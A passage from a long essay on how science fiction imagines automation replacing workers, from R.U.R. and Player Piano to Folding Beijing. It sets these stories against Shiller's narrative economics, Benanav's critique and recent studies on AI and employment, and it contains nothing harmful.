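4. Europe shared out the remaining work by cutting everyone's hours, but this "saps the vitality of the economy".
5. The best answer is to "reduce the time a certain portion of the population spends living" and to keep those people busy while they are awake.
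6. Inflation then hardly touches them. People who can get loans spend the newly printed money, and the price of basic necessities stays where it was.

The first step describes the displacement effect correctly but leaves out the new work that can offset it, even though the old man says in his speech that services produce more than 85 per cent of the city's output. Lao Ge's pessimism is still reasonable if robots are also taking service jobs, as they are in First Space.

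The second step holds for protections that employers pay for, such as payroll taxes or rules against dismissal, but it is much weaker against a cash payment funded from other taxes. If every sorter earns what Lao Dao does, their wages come to 200 billion yuan a month. If Wu Wen's machines cost 50 billion a month, the city could install them and pay each former sorter 7,500 yuan a month without requiring any work, and still spend no more than it does now. The sorters would lose a quarter of their income but could look for other work, and the noodle sellers would keep most of their trade.

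So the official needs another reason to prefer jobs to payments, and Lao Ge doesn't give one. Perhaps the officials are afraid of what idle people would do. They may also worry that First Space would stop paying people it no longer needed, which is roughly what happens to Kress's Livers.

Step five, putting people to sleep, partly defeats itself, because people who are asleep stop buying things as well as looking for work. Take a town of 90 workers who produce only for one another, with full-time work for 60. If everyone sleeps through a third of their waking time, they offer the labour of 60 people. But they also consume a third less, which leaves work for 40, so the same proportion of the town's labour is still surplus. The scheme can work in Beijing only because the rubbish comes from other people, who are awake at other times. It also saves space and food, and leaves the poor very little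 time to complain.

Lao Ge's claim about inflation is more plausible. New money raises the prices of whatever its first recipients buy, and the classes in this city buy very different things. Lao Dao's morning meal costs 100 yuan, while Lao Ge guesses that a single dish from the banquet would cost 10,000 or more. But the poor would notice nothing only if the two markets were almost completely separate. A farmer who can sell a pig to either class will want First Space's price, so pork will cost more in Third Space too unless the automated farms can easily raise more pigs.

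Tangtang's schooling is a stronger counterexample from Hao's own plot. Parents with money have bought up most of the places at decent kindergartens, and other parents queue for more than forty hours with no guarantee of a place. Cheap noodles don't help Lao Dao if the one thing he badly wants, a kindergarten place for Tangtang, goes to whoever can pay most.

### A job kept as a favour

Unlike Lem's Drudgelings and Brain's unemployed, Lao Dao keeps his job and his wage, and he still believes the job matters. His father's family celebrated for three days when his father was hired at the waste station. The Reeks and Wrecks in *Player Piano* know that their jobs are make-work, but Lao Dao doesn't learn this about his own until the banquet. Even then, he can't decide whether automatic waste processing would be good or bad.

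Hao's arrangement is kinder to the worker's pride than Vonnegut's, but it depends on his not knowing that a machine could do his job. It also leaves him without the power to bargain by striking, because his employer doesn't need him. Twenty million people have jobs only because one official turns down the machine, and they have to hope that his successor does too.

The end of the story shows how little the time of people outside First Space counts. The old man delays the next turn of the ground because somebody has to reprint a conference declaration and put copies into about 3,000 folders. He then reverses the turn because Wu Wen has left a data key in the banquet hall. The ground finally starts turning 45 minutes late, while the 25 million people of Second Space wait. As Lao Dao climbs home through the gap, it closes and traps his leg.

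### Hao on inequality

Folding Beijing began with a taxi driver's complaint to Hao about how hard it was to get his daughter into a school in Beijing, according to Caixin Global's *Award-Winning Sci-Fi Writer Hao Jingfang Sets Her Sights Closer to Home* (2017). Hao said she wanted to expose society's injustices, Zhou reported in *Young writer’s fantastical tale of class inequality in Beijing*.

In an August 2016 essay for Uncanny Magazine, *I Want to Write A History of Inequality*, Hao explained her interest in inequality. As a physics student, she had tried to fit the distribution of American household incomes to the formula for how energy spreads among the particles of a gas. Random collisions in a gas leave a few particles with a great deal of energy and most with little, without anyone arranging it. She wanted to know whether inequality was "so natural it led to despair".

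Hao's reading of Chinese history is nearly as bleak. Dynasty after dynasty divided the land into equal plots, and each time it ended up in large estates again. She adds that if governments had prevented this, the economy would have stayed stuck with inefficient household farms. The old man at the banquet faces much the same choice, between using the efficient method and keeping everyone employed. Hao gives him a decent reason for his decision and doesn't present him as a villain.

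Since finishing her doctorate, Hao has worked at the China Development Research Foundation, a non-profit founded by a State Council research centre. It writes policy proposals, runs an annual forum for ministers and heads of large companies, and builds kindergartens in poor mountain villages. She describes it as a group that "can touch First Space, but chooses to cheer on Third Space". Her work at the forum cannot have inspired the similar banquet in the story, because she posted the story before she took the job.

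### Readers in China and abroad

*Folding Beijing* was not an immediate success in China. Uncanny Magazine's *Hao Jingfang’s Folding Beijing and the Chinese Xingyun (Nebula) Awards* records that it lost a leading Chinese prize for short stories to Ping Zongqi's "Smart Life". Its reception there changed after it won the Hugo. An article that month in 科技日报 (2016), the Science and Technology Daily, called it realistic science fiction and said that people from elsewhere who were struggling to make a living in Beijing recognised themselves in it. The article's writer was most frightened by the indifference of a world where everything seems orderly and proper.

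A year later, Tian Song used the word "folded", in quotation marks, in *文明的末梢、碎屑與崩解* (田, 2017), his review of a study of people who live off Beijing's rubbish. He applied it to a community just outside the Sixth Ring Road that even blue-collar residents hardly know, and was probably alluding to Hao.

Foreign readers paid more attention to the machines. Boing Boing, which found the story through the economics blog Marginal Revolution, described it in *Folding Beijing* (2016) as being about "the obsolescence of labor and the preservation of privilege". In the Polish study *„To, czego nie można zmienić, można jedynie cierpliwie znosić* (2019), Wnuk reads it as a metaphor for rigid classes and for technology that makes people superfluous. A historian assigned it in a university course on East Asia and liked that the bridge between rich and poor is a graduate student, according to Frog in Well's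 *Folding Beijing* (2015). The investor Kai-Fu Lee cited it in his book *AI Superpowers* (2018), according to a reader's notes, *Folding Beijing (sci-fi)* (2022).

In June 2026 a Chinese studio released a clip from *Folding City*, a short film it made with AI. According to the synopsis on the film site 时光网 (2026), the film moves the story to another world where resources are scarce and makes Qin Tian the hero. He travels to the top level for love, alongside a man who wants to save his daughter. The synopsis doesn't mention waste workers or automation, so the film may leave out the reason Hao's city folds.

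Hao became part of China's argument about AI and work that same month. IT之家's *科幻作家郝景芳承认新书的AI写作比重占到一半，引发网络争议* (2026), a technology news report, said AI had written half of her new children's novel, *Galaxy Academy*. She said that readers couldn't tell which half, and that her editor kept praising how well she was writing this year. Some people online accused her of giving up writing.

*郝景芳用AI写书没问题，该追问的是这三件事* (2026), a commentary on the business site Huxiu (虎嗅), defended Hao's use of AI to write books but argued that writers who can afford the best AI get ahead of those who can't, and that established writers also have the advantage of publishers and publicity. It quoted Hao's view that AI can score 90 in any field but can't replace people who score 99, and concluded that AI would take over nine-tenths of writing and that other trades would follow.

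In an October interview, 羊城派's *专访郝景芳* (2026), Hao compared AI to a food market and said that people still have to do the cooking. That is encouraging for highly skilled people. First Space also has a place for them, and Lao Ge got in through talent and hard work. But neither of Hao's comparisons offers any encouragement to the people who score 80.

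## What the stories share, where they differ and how their economics holds up

In most of the stories other than *Folding Beijing*, machines have already replaced human workers, often before the story begins, and the authors differ mainly on what happens to everyone afterwards.

| Story | Which jobs go first | How fast | Who owns the machines | How people without work live | What gives life meaning |
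|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Čapek, *R.U.R.* | Factory work | A decade or two | Companies | Badly, until goods cost almost nothing | Self-improvement for Domin, toil for Alquist |
| Vonnegut, *Player Piano* | Skilled machinists, later engineers | One war and its aftermath | Industry, which engineers run | Pay for make-work or the army, plus insurance | Being needed |
| Pohl, "The Midas Plague" | Factory work | Already over | Left vague | Compulsory rations | Work, as a privilege |
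| Lem, twenty-fourth voyage | Factory work | One wave of inventions | A small upper class | They starve | They die before it matters |
| Banks, Culture novels | All drudgery | Over generations | Nobody | Everything is free | Games, art, helping other civilisations |
| Kress, Beggars trilogy | Manual work | Within a lifetime | Private companies | Food and services in return for votes | Leisure for Livers, achievement for the Sleepless |
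| Brain, *Manna* | Restaurant managers, then pilots | About 40 years | Shareholders; in Australia, residents jointly | Windowless blocks, or 1,000 credits a week | Hobbies and volunteer projects |
| Doctorow, *Down and Out in the Magic Kingdom* | Nearly all jobs | Already over | Whoever the public prefers | Free food and a tiny bed | Other people's respect |
| Stross, *Accelerando* | Lawyers and company owners | A few decades | Companies that own one another | Other people's gratitude, then refuge near Saturn | Generosity |
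| Vinge, *Rainbows End* | Older professionals | During one man's illness | Left vague | Family, retraining and piecework | Learning to do something new |
| Hao, *Folding Beijing* | Farm and factory work | Mostly before the city folded | The city, in the case of waste | Hand sorting and long sleep | A useful job and a daughter's schooling |

### Fast machines and few new jobs

Nearly all of these writers assume that once a machine can do a job, machines will soon do it everywhere. Čapek and Brain at least give a reason, since their companies must automate or lose to rivals that do. Pohl and Doctorow start their stories after the change is over, so they don't have to describe the years when people who have lost one job are looking for another.

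Most of the writers also assume that hardly anyone will think of new work for people to do. Vinge, who includes schools and piecework, is the clearest exception. This may be partly because a novelist has to invent a new job and make it believable, while readers already know what a machinist or a pilot does when a story takes that job away.

Economists now disagree about these two assumptions. A Carnegie Endowment paper from April 2026 sorts well-known commentators by how soon they expect AI to do many work tasks reliably and how strong they think the forces creating new jobs are. It puts Dario Amodei and Sam Altman among "the alarmed", who expect fast progress and weak job creation, and Daron Acemoglu among "the patient". Most of the novelists would also fall among the alarmed.

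Small differences in how fast machines take over jobs matter a great deal. Suppose machines take over three of a town's original 100 jobs each year, and people think of two new ones. After ten years, ten people have no work. If the machines take over only two jobs a year, everyone still has work.

### Ownership or purpose

Shiller separates two fears about machines, one about inequality and one about losing the meaning people find in work. The stories divide in much the same way. Lem and Brain think the main trouble is that a few people own the machines. In Vonnegut's and Pohl's stories, everyone has enough to live on but people are still unhappy. Banks assumes that common ownership is already in place, and people in his ten books still look for something to do.

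Lost income and lost usefulness are different problems in these stories, and solving one doesn't solve the other. Lem's Drudgelings would have survived on the $30 a week that John Averageman gets in *Player Piano*. A share in the Ilium Works would have made Averageman richer, but he would have been just as useless.

Shiller also notes that economists usually assume people want goods and would rather avoid work. On that view Averageman, with his television and his insurance, has little to complain about, as the Young Engineer argues in Vonnegut's play. Robert Theobald, who helped draft the Triple Revolution memorandum, rejected this view. He wanted society to find "purpose and meaning and rights to resources" for everybody, and trusted people to find purpose themselves once they were free of drudgery.

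In "Robotic Freedom", Brain considers several other remedies. He wouldn't ban robots, because he thinks people would then be scrubbing toilets for another thousand years, and Hao's waste workers are in roughly that position. He doesn't want the government to give tens of millions of people meaningless jobs, as the government in Vonnegut's novel does. He would love the shorter working week that Keynes predicted, but he sees poor Americans working 60 hours a week in two or three jobs. He settles on paying people and letting them decide what to do. His evidence that they would use the time well includes the volunteers who built Linux, a free operating system. But people who write an operating system in their spare time are better than most at organising their days without an employer.

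Ownership looks like a harder problem than purpose. People without jobs can try one thing after another if they have an income, but without one they go hungry even if they have a purpose. Changing who owns the machines also takes something from their present owners, whereas Averageman can take up the violin without anyone losing anything. Rudy Hertz is the hardest case for this view, because no payment can make other people need his skill.

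### Whose work is missing

The stories contain little about unpaid work. Brain's example of wasted talent is J. K. Rowling, who went on public assistance because she had no child care and so couldn't take a job. He overlooks that she was already doing demanding, unpaid work by bringing up a child. A robot that took over that work would add nobody to the unemployment figures. But Brain's stipend would reach everyone who does it, which is a better argument for the stipend than the one he makes.

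Paid care gets more attention in recent short films. Graham describes one from 2016, *B.E.N. Bionically Engineered Nursing*, in which a puffy white robot cooks for an old woman called Claudine, gives her medicine and dances for her. One morning she lies in bed staring ahead, and the robot keeps asking whether she would like to get up. A charity sponsored the film, which ends with the message that only human beings can help fight loneliness. Among the longer works, care has the largest role in *Folding Beijing*, where Lao Dao risks prison to pay for Tangtang's kindergarten.

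Workers in poorer countries are mostly absent from these stories. In *Manna*, Burt mentions them to win an argument, and Stross mentions Microsoft's programmers in Mumbai in passing. Hao writes about a capital city. None of these stories follows a garment worker whose foreign customers have bought sewing robots, even though she would have no claim on an American stipend and no vote in the country that automated.

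Enslaved workers are absent from the stories too, which is odd given that the word "robot" comes from the Czech for forced labour. Shiller recounts that the cotton gin of the 1790s took over the slow job of picking seeds out of cotton by hand, which caused some concern that the price of slaves would fall, but prices generally rose until the Civil War. Cheaper cleaning made cotton more profitable, so planters wanted more people to plant and pick it. This was the productivity effect that economists describe, but the workers gained nothing from the higher demand for their labour because they were not free to take a better offer.

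### Who buys what the machines make

The demand problem starts when wages stop coming back to companies as sales. On an imaginary island, companies sell $1,000 of goods a week, pay $800 in wages and keep $200 in profit. Workers spend everything they earn, the owners spend their $200, and prices don't change. The companies then buy robots that halve the labour needed for each dollar of sales.

1. Wages fall from $800 to $400. Workers spend $400 and owners $200, so sales fall to $600.
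2. Companies selling $600 of goods need only $240 of labour. Workers spend $240, and sales fall to $440.
3. Each round is smaller than the last, and sales settle at about $333, with workers spending $133 and owners $200.

The general rule is:

sales = spending that doesn't come from wages ÷ (1 − wages per dollar of sales)

Before the robots this was $200 ÷ 0.2, or $1,000. Afterwards it is $200 ÷ 0.6.

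The owners end up with a profit of $200, the same as before they bought the robots. Each of them still had a good reason to buy, because a company that automates alone saves on wages and loses very few of its customers. To get sales back to $1,000, the island needs another $400 of spending a week.

| What happens | Remaining workers spend | Owners spend on goods | Companies spend on new machines | People the robots replaced spend | Sales |
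|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the robots | $400 | $200 | $0 | $400 | $1,000 |
| Nothing fills the gap | $133 | $200 | $0 | $0 | $333 |
| Owners buy more for themselves | $400 | $600 | $0 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Companies invest | $400 | $200 | $400 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Government taxes profits and pays the jobless | $400 | $200 | $0 | $400 | $1,000 |
| Owners hire the jobless as tutors and trainers | $400 | $200 | $0 | $400 | $1,000 |

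If the owners buy yachts or the companies buy machines, the factories stay as busy as before, but half the workers still have no income. Like Stross's companies, these owners don't need the unemployed as customers. People without work need to eat, and that is a better reason for Brain's stipend than keeping up sales.

In Lem's story, nothing replaces the wages that workers lose to machines, so the owners lose their customers. In the American half of *Manna*, the welfare blocks replace only a little of the lost spending, and the economy shrinks. Vonnegut and Kress rely on public support, as do Brain's essays, though in Kress it lasts only as long as the taxpayers stay. Stross's companies trade with one another, and Hao's city keeps paying wages for work a machine could do. Pohl's problem is the opposite, more goods than people want to consume, and he solves it by making robots consume them.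 Čapek's Domin is counting on falling prices, which don't help people who have no money. Banks and Doctorow abolish money, and Vinge doesn't address how people without wages would buy things.

None of these writers says much about the possibility that the rich will hire everybody else. In the New York Times opinion piece *Why the AI job apocalypse (probably) won't happen*, the economist Alex Imas argues that as people get richer, they spend more on human company and attention, such as tutors who know their children and doctors who make house calls. He expects this "relational sector" to grow enormously. It could well fill the gap in sales, but half the workers on the island would then depend on what ten or twenty rich families felt like paying for.

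Spending can also fall before any robots arrive. If the island's workers feared for their jobs and saved a tenth of their wages, sales would drop from $1,000 to about $714. Shiller thinks something like this deepened the Great Depression. According to Roytburg (2026), in *Nobel laureate economist warns AI jobs apocalypse fears*, he points out that only about 2 per cent of American households owned shares in 1929, so the crash can't have caused most of the damage, and he blames a sudden drop in spending by people unsure of their future income.

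American sales have held up so far. Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) reports on a group of office-based industries that produce more than 40 per cent of the country's output with about 20 per cent of its workers. Employment in them fell by 1.9 per cent after November 2022, yet their output kept growing. Private employment elsewhere rose by 4.1 per cent over the same period, so wages from other industries pay for part of that output, as does the enormous investment in AI. If that investment stopped before wages recovered, the island's arithmetic would look much more relevant.

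### Office workers before cooks and cleaners

In many of the stories, machines replace manual and service workers first. So far, the jobs lost to AI have been mostly in offices, and the workers affected are more like Stross's lawyers or Brain's restaurant managers than Lem's factory hands.

The Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, published a report on this in November 2026 with RAISE US, a new organisation that works on retraining. According to *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026), the researchers extended the 2005 to 2019 growth trend in American white-collar employment. The trend reaches about 33.4 million jobs, but the actual figure is about 31.9 million, which leaves 1.5 million missing. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. So fewer than half of the missing jobs ever existed,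 and the rest are jobs that would have appeared if the old trend had continued.

The researchers say the missing workers "aren't being laid off" but were never hired. In the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of job advertisements in industries that use a lot of AI was 3 to 8 per cent below its 2021–2026 average, while the share across the whole economy hardly changed.

A shortfall in jobs against a projected trend is weaker evidence of job loss than actual dismissals, because it depends on whether office employment would have kept growing as it did before the pandemic. The researchers say that higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the shortfall. RAISE US also has a cause to promote. According to Boak (2026), in *AI is plowing through the workplace*, it started with more than $500 million for education and training, and its partners include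 Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation.

Few of the novels prepare readers for this kind of job loss. Čapek's factories get rid of their workmen, and Burger-G's software reads Steven Canis his termination terms while a guard stands by. A graduate who sends 200 applications and hears nothing is less dramatic. Vonnegut came nearest, with his remark about no longer having to train machinists. The economist Claudia Sahm has raised a similar issue about office work, asking where senior people will come from if the junior jobs disappear. EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* mentions her question alongside a contrary example from Casey Mulligan, who said that AI tools he built in two federal offices had increased the demand for economists.

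Automation may still displace manual and service workers. Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Workforce in motion*, a projection from the consultancy McKinsey, that about 11 million Americans (range 6 to 16 million) may have to leave declining occupations over the next decade. More than 70 per cent of the declining employment is in the lowest-paid two-fifths of jobs, mainly office support, retail and transport. They expect the economy to create more jobs than automation replaces, but only about one in seven of the displaced workers could change occupation with little or no retraining. About 85 per cent of the growing jobs require a credential, so many of these workers would need a school like Robert Gu's.

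### What the payroll and survey data show

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that AI is reducing employment. It uses monthly records from ADP, a payroll company, covering millions of American workers up to June 2026, to compare occupations more exposed to AI, meaning those in which it can do more of the work, with less exposed ones. The study found no widespread job loss. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the more exposed occupations was 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with employment in the less exposed ones. For example, if both groups had started with 100 jobs and the less exposed group had grown to 110, the more exposed group would have ended with about 89. The study found no such gap among experienced workers.

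The gap came mainly from reduced hiring, as in the Burning Glass report. It was concentrated in occupations where people use AI mostly to automate tasks rather than to help with them, as would be expected if AI were displacing workers. It remained when the researchers left out technology firms and allowed for rising interest rates and remote work. But it shrank when they allowed for education, and some of the trends had begun before generative AI. The gap is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys. The researchers call their findings early indicators and don't claim to have shown the cause.

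The Budget Lab at Yale looked at the whole workforce instead. If AI were replacing workers on a large scale, the share of people in the jobs most exposed to it should fall, and more of the unemployed should come from those jobs. Neither had happened 33 months after ChatGPT's release, according to the researchers' summary for Brookings, *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse*. The mix of occupations was changing slightly faster than it had after computers and the internet arrived, but the faster change began before ChatGPT. An update on 14 October 2026 still found no clear link between AI use and employment, EconoTimes reports.

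These results can be reconciled. The Yale researchers wrote that their method would detect a large disruption but could miss a small one. If young people in exposed occupations made up 2 per cent of all workers and a fifth of their jobs vanished, total employment would fall by only 0.4 per cent.

*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) is a more direct challenge, because it also covers people aged 22 to 25. Fairlie and Wu used the monthly government survey behind the official unemployment rate and compared the summer of 2026 with the previous four summers, since graduates look for work in those months. Unemployment among recent graduates did not jump, and it did not rise significantly compared with older graduates or young people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but weren't searching raised the rate by nearly two percentage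 points without changing the conclusion.

Both findings could still be right. A graduate who can't get work as a programmer and takes a job in a café leaves an exposed occupation without becoming unemployed. The government survey is also much smaller than ADP's records, so it could miss a modest rise. But Fairlie and Wu's results make it hard to argue that AI had shut large numbers of graduates out of work altogether by August 2026.

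Researchers also disagree about timing. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* describes a 2026 study by Iscenko and Millet, who found that job advertisements fell more in occupations more exposed to AI, but that the fall began in 2022. ChatGPT came out only at the end of November that year. The same review cites Eckhardt and Goldschlag, who found in 2025 that unemployment had risen less in the more exposed occupations.

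Employers' statements about AI need some care, because executives have reason to blame it for layoffs they wanted anyway. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, notes that some of these layoffs seem intended to free up cash for AI spending or to undo pandemic hiring. In a Strada Institute survey of nearly 1,500 executives, 46 per cent of employers that had at least explored AI reported more entry-level hiring in 2025, and 13 per cent reported less (Kentucky Chamber, *New Report Examines How AI Is Reshaping Entry-Level Hiring*, 2026). But the survey counts employers, not jobs, and one large bank can cancel more vacancies than dozens of small firms create.

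The ADP study found that employers were adjusting jobs rather than basic pay. Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, found nearly the reverse. Working for the investment firm Apollo, they studied 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025 and measured exposure to AI by what people used Anthropic's Claude for. Employment in heavily exposed occupations didn't change detectably after 2023, but real wage growth fell by 6.7 per cent, and by 10.7 per cent for the lowest-paid quarter. Top earners had no measurable loss. Edlich and Slok put the total loss at $28 billion a year for 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each. The two studies cover different groups and periods, which may account for some of the conflict but probably not all of it.

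If Edlich and Slok are right, the present looks more like the long middle of *Manna*, in which people still have jobs but the owners keep the gains, than like the story's welfare blocks. Their largest figure, a 24.3 per cent fall for service workers, calls for caution because it may rest on a handful of occupations, as few service jobs involve much chatbot use.

Adoption has been slower than most of the stories assume. The Yale researchers found little match between the jobs in which AI could save time and those in which people used Claude. Privacy rules and fear of liability slowed adoption in law, finance and medicine, and radiologists were busier and better paid than ever, although software could already outperform doctors at parts of their work. The researchers thought the bigger risk would come when companies rebuilt whole processes around AI. About half of ordinary chatbot use helped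 people with a task they were still doing themselves, but businesses handed AI the whole job in 77 per cent of the tasks they built into their own software. Those figures date from 2025, so they are weak evidence of how fast companies are moving now.

### Benanav's case against automation

According to Penner's (2021) review of *Automation and the Future of Work* (2020), its author, the historian Aaron Benanav, agrees that there is too little demand for labour but blames decades of slow economic growth rather than automation. In his account, too many countries built factories to sell the same goods, markets filled up and investment in industry slowed. Nothing replaced manufacturing as a source of growth, so workers moved into services, where output per worker is low.

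Made-up numbers can illustrate his point about productivity. Employment growth roughly equals output growth minus growth in productivity, or output per worker. If a country's output grows by 6 per cent a year and productivity by 4 per cent, employment grows by about 2 per cent. If output growth then drops to 1 per cent and productivity growth to 2 per cent, employment shrinks by about 1 per cent. A visitor to the factories would see more goods and fewer people and blame the machines, even though productivity is growing half as fast as before. Daniel Bell used similar arithmetic against the Triple Revolution committee in 1965.

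Benanav expects bad jobs more than mass unemployment, because most people who lose work can't afford to stay idle, so they take whatever hours they can get. "There are simply too few jobs for too many people," he writes, as quoted in The Nation's *Has Labor Become More or Less Powerful Over the Last Two Decades?*. He doubts that a basic income would achieve much while employers are strong and unions weak. He wants people to own and plan production together and share the necessary work, which is close to Banks's starting point. Like Banks, he would change society first and then ask what technology it needs.

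Workers' Liberty's *Automation will not abolish work* (2021), a socialist review of Benanav's book, argues that he leaves too stark a choice between stagnation and total automation. It considers it more likely that companies will adopt new technology unevenly, removing some jobs and creating others at different speeds. The American office industries also fit Benanav's account badly, because their output has grown while their employment has fallen. Slow growth can't explain that. AI could, but so could overhiring in 2021, since companies with more staff than they needed could produce more with fewer people.

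Benanav's earlier argument also conflicts with that of Gene Sperling, an adviser to three Democratic presidents, who argued in November 2026 that governments should aim for full employment instead of relying on cash payments. Irwin and Brown report that Sperling would spend revenue from AI's productivity gains on jobs in caregiving, education and public services. Benanav thinks post-war full employment came from industrial expansion and owed little to government spending, so he would expect such a plan to disappoint. But Sperling's plan doesn't need private industry to revive, because the government can pay carers directly. It would also pay people for some of the work that Brain overlooked in Rowling's case.

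Benanav is more persuasive about the long decline of factory work, and about countries where unemployment pay barely exists, than about American office work since 2022. The workers he has in mind are more like Jane, who earns the minimum wage and takes instructions through a headset, or Lao Dao, who works a five-hour shift every two days, than like anyone living in a terrafoam block.

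## Do stories change what the public expects of automation?

Economists disagree about how many jobs AI has already removed, but most Americans expect it to remove more. Roytburg reports that in March 2026, 70 per cent told the pollster Quinnipiac that AI would leave fewer jobs for people, up from 56 per cent a year earlier. By then, writers had been describing that outcome for a century. Robert Shiller's theory of economic narratives is one explanation of how their stories could have spread the fear.

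Shiller uses "economic narrative" to mean a popular story that spreads between people and changes their economic decisions. Shiller (2017), in *Narrative Economics*, adds that such a story is usually simple, has some human interest and gives people something to talk about. A whole novel hardly fits that description. If *Player Piano* spreads in this way, people pass on a sentence or two about machines that took everybody's job, and many of them will never have read the book.

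### How a story spreads

Shiller borrows his equations from a model of disease that Kermack and McKendrick published in 1927. The model splits a population into S people who haven't picked up the story, I people who are telling it and R people who have stopped. Each day the three numbers change as follows:

- change in S = −cSI
- change in I = cSI − rI
- change in R = rI

The contagion rate, c, is the chance that one teller wins over one particular listener in a day. The forgetting rate, r, is the share of tellers who lose interest each day.

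Shiller's example has 100 people, one of whom starts telling the story, with c at 0.005 and r at 0.05. On the first day the teller wins over 0.005 × 99 × 1, or about half a person, and has a 5 per cent chance of giving up, so the number of tellers rises by almost half. It keeps rising while cS is greater than r, which here means until only ten people are left to win over. At that point about 67 people are telling the story and 23 have stopped. The number of tellers then falls toward zero, even though nobody has refuted the story and neither rate has changed.

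A less catchy story reaches far fewer people:

| Contagion rate | Forgetting rate | People the first teller can expect to win over | People out of 100 who ever tell it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.05 | 9.9 | Nearly 100 |
| 0.001 | 0.05 | 2.0 | 80 |
| 0.0006 | 0.05 | 1.2 | 35 |
| 0.00025 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 2 |

In a given population, the number of people a story eventually reaches depends only on c divided by r. If both rates double, the story spreads twice as fast but reaches the same number of people. The equations do not include whether the story is true, and Shiller concludes that an idea's lasting influence does not prove it is correct.

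His main example is the Laffer curve, a diagram that its supporters used to argue that lower tax rates could bring in more revenue. The economist Arthur Laffer reputedly drew it on a restaurant napkin in 1974, but the idea became popular only in 1978, when a journalist described the dinner, the napkin and the powerful guests. Laffer couldn't remember the occasion. Economists objected that American taxes weren't high enough for the argument to work, but they had no scene as memorable as the one with the napkin. Novelists have plenty of such scenes. Rudy Hertz putting a coin in the player piano, for example, is easier to retell than a table of labour's share of income.

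The model also allows for long delays. Shiller looked at four well-known economic theories, and three became visible in his counts more than a decade after publication. *Player Piano*, which sold poorly in 1952 and found its readers in the 1960s, would fit that pattern. But almost anything else would fit the model too, because with suitable rates it can produce a craze that lasts a week or a century. A curve that rises and then falls is therefore weak evidence that contagion produced it.

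### What word counts can show

Shiller tracks narratives mostly by counting words in newspapers and scanned books. He finds that talk of "technological unemployment" spread in the 1920s and 1930s, followed by a second wave in the 1960s around the word "automation", when one author complained of a "huge spate of alarmist literature". The phrase "Triple Revolution", the title of a memorandum that Robert Theobald helped to draft, became popular and faded in the same decade. Theobald was for a time more famous than Kenneth Arrow and Paul Samuelson, two of the century's leading economists, but is now almost forgotten.

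These counts show when people wrote about machines and jobs, but not why. Stories might have frightened people, or people might have lost their jobs and then written about it. New machines could also have produced both the layoffs and the stories. Writers in the early 1960s could see the unemployment and the new computers, so they had reason to discuss automation even if they had read no fiction. The 1920s fit Shiller's argument better, because the phrase was already spreading before the Depression. But *R.U.R.* and the new factories arrived in the same decade, and word counts can't separate their effects.

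Shiller admits that he knows of no controlled experiment proving that changing narratives cause booms and slumps, and that the slump may come first and the story afterwards. Words also change meaning. Newspapers used the phrase "Great Depression" far more in 2009 than in the 1930s, partly because people living through the Depression hadn't yet settled on the name.

He is less careful about particular recessions. He writes that fear of losing work to technology helped create the conditions for the crisis of 2007 to 2009, and points to the arrival of Facebook, YouTube and the iPhone in the preceding years. These products may have given people the impression that new companies had no jobs for ordinary workers, but he gives no evidence that this made anyone spend less. Some worrying story circulates before almost any recession, so an economist who looks for one will usually find it.

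One of Shiller's surveys comes closer to showing causation. Since 1989 he has asked institutional investors and high-income Americans how likely a stock market crash is. With William Goetzmann and Dasol Kim, he found that people gave higher odds if an earthquake had struck within 30 miles of them in the previous 30 days. A small local earthquake provides little information about share prices, so something other than financial news moved their expectations. Shiller guesses that the earthquake started frightening conversations, but the shaking alone might have been enough.

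### Fear that helps to cause what people fear

On 22 June 2026 Shiller applied the theory to AI in an essay for The New York Times. He accepts that AI could lower employment but worries more about "the potency of the fear it is generating", according to the passage in *NYTimes Opinion* (2026), a post on the blog New Savanna. If enough people put off buying a house or having children, sales fall, as they did on the imaginary island whose workers saved out of fear. Companies then dismiss workers, and the job losses people feared happen.

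The writer Catherine Hackett described the same trap in 1932. She was buying only necessities until prices stopped falling, and she could see that recovery would never come if all twenty million American housewives did the same. But that gave her no reason to buy more, because her own purchases made no difference.

According to Roytburg's summary of the history in Shiller's essay, journalists blamed factory machines for the downturn of 1957 and 1958 and called it the "Automation Recession", but later accounts treat it as an ordinary slump. This is a good example of people wrongly blaming machines, but it doesn't show that their mistake made the slump worse. The better evidence is a recent paper's finding that one of Franklin Roosevelt's radio talks, in 1935, raised spending more in cities where more people could hear it. Comparing cities helps to separate the talk's effect from whatever else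 was happening in the country that year. But the speaker was a president asking for confidence, and a novelist has a smaller audience and less authority.

Shiller cites reports that fear of AI is worsening a hiring freeze and contributing to record lows in consumer sentiment. American sales have so far held up despite the gloom, so fear may be more likely to affect the economy through employers than through shoppers. A manager who leaves a junior post empty because they expect AI to do the work soon has removed a job, even if AI never does that work. Such decisions could produce a hiring shortfall much like the one the Burning Glass Institute found, but so could AI that is actually doing the work.

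### Surveys of people who watch science fiction

For *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media* (2022), Nader, Toprac and colleagues surveyed 1,222 people in the United States in spring 2020, with quotas for age, education and gender. When asked to tick what they thought AI could do, 624 people (51 per cent) chose "replace human jobs", which tied for first place with thinking logically. Only 87 thought AI could feel emotion. Almost as many people ticked entertainment (560) as the news (572) as a source of information about AI.

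The researchers calculated that people who got information from entertainment were 1.39 times as likely as others to say that AI could replace jobs. For the news the figure was 1.45, so entertainment had no special connection with this belief. Both links might even arise because people could choose as many answers as they liked to each question, and someone who ticks several sources will probably tick several AI abilities too.

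The researchers then compared people who thought entertainment portrays AI realistically with people who thought it doesn't. Their counts convert into these percentages:

| Belief about AI | Entertainment is realistic | Entertainment is unrealistic |
|---|---|---|
| It can replace human jobs | 54% | 69% |
| It can run surveillance on people | 45% | 59% |
| It can take over the world | 24% | 19% |
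| Optimistic about its future (of those who took a side) | 83% | 64% |

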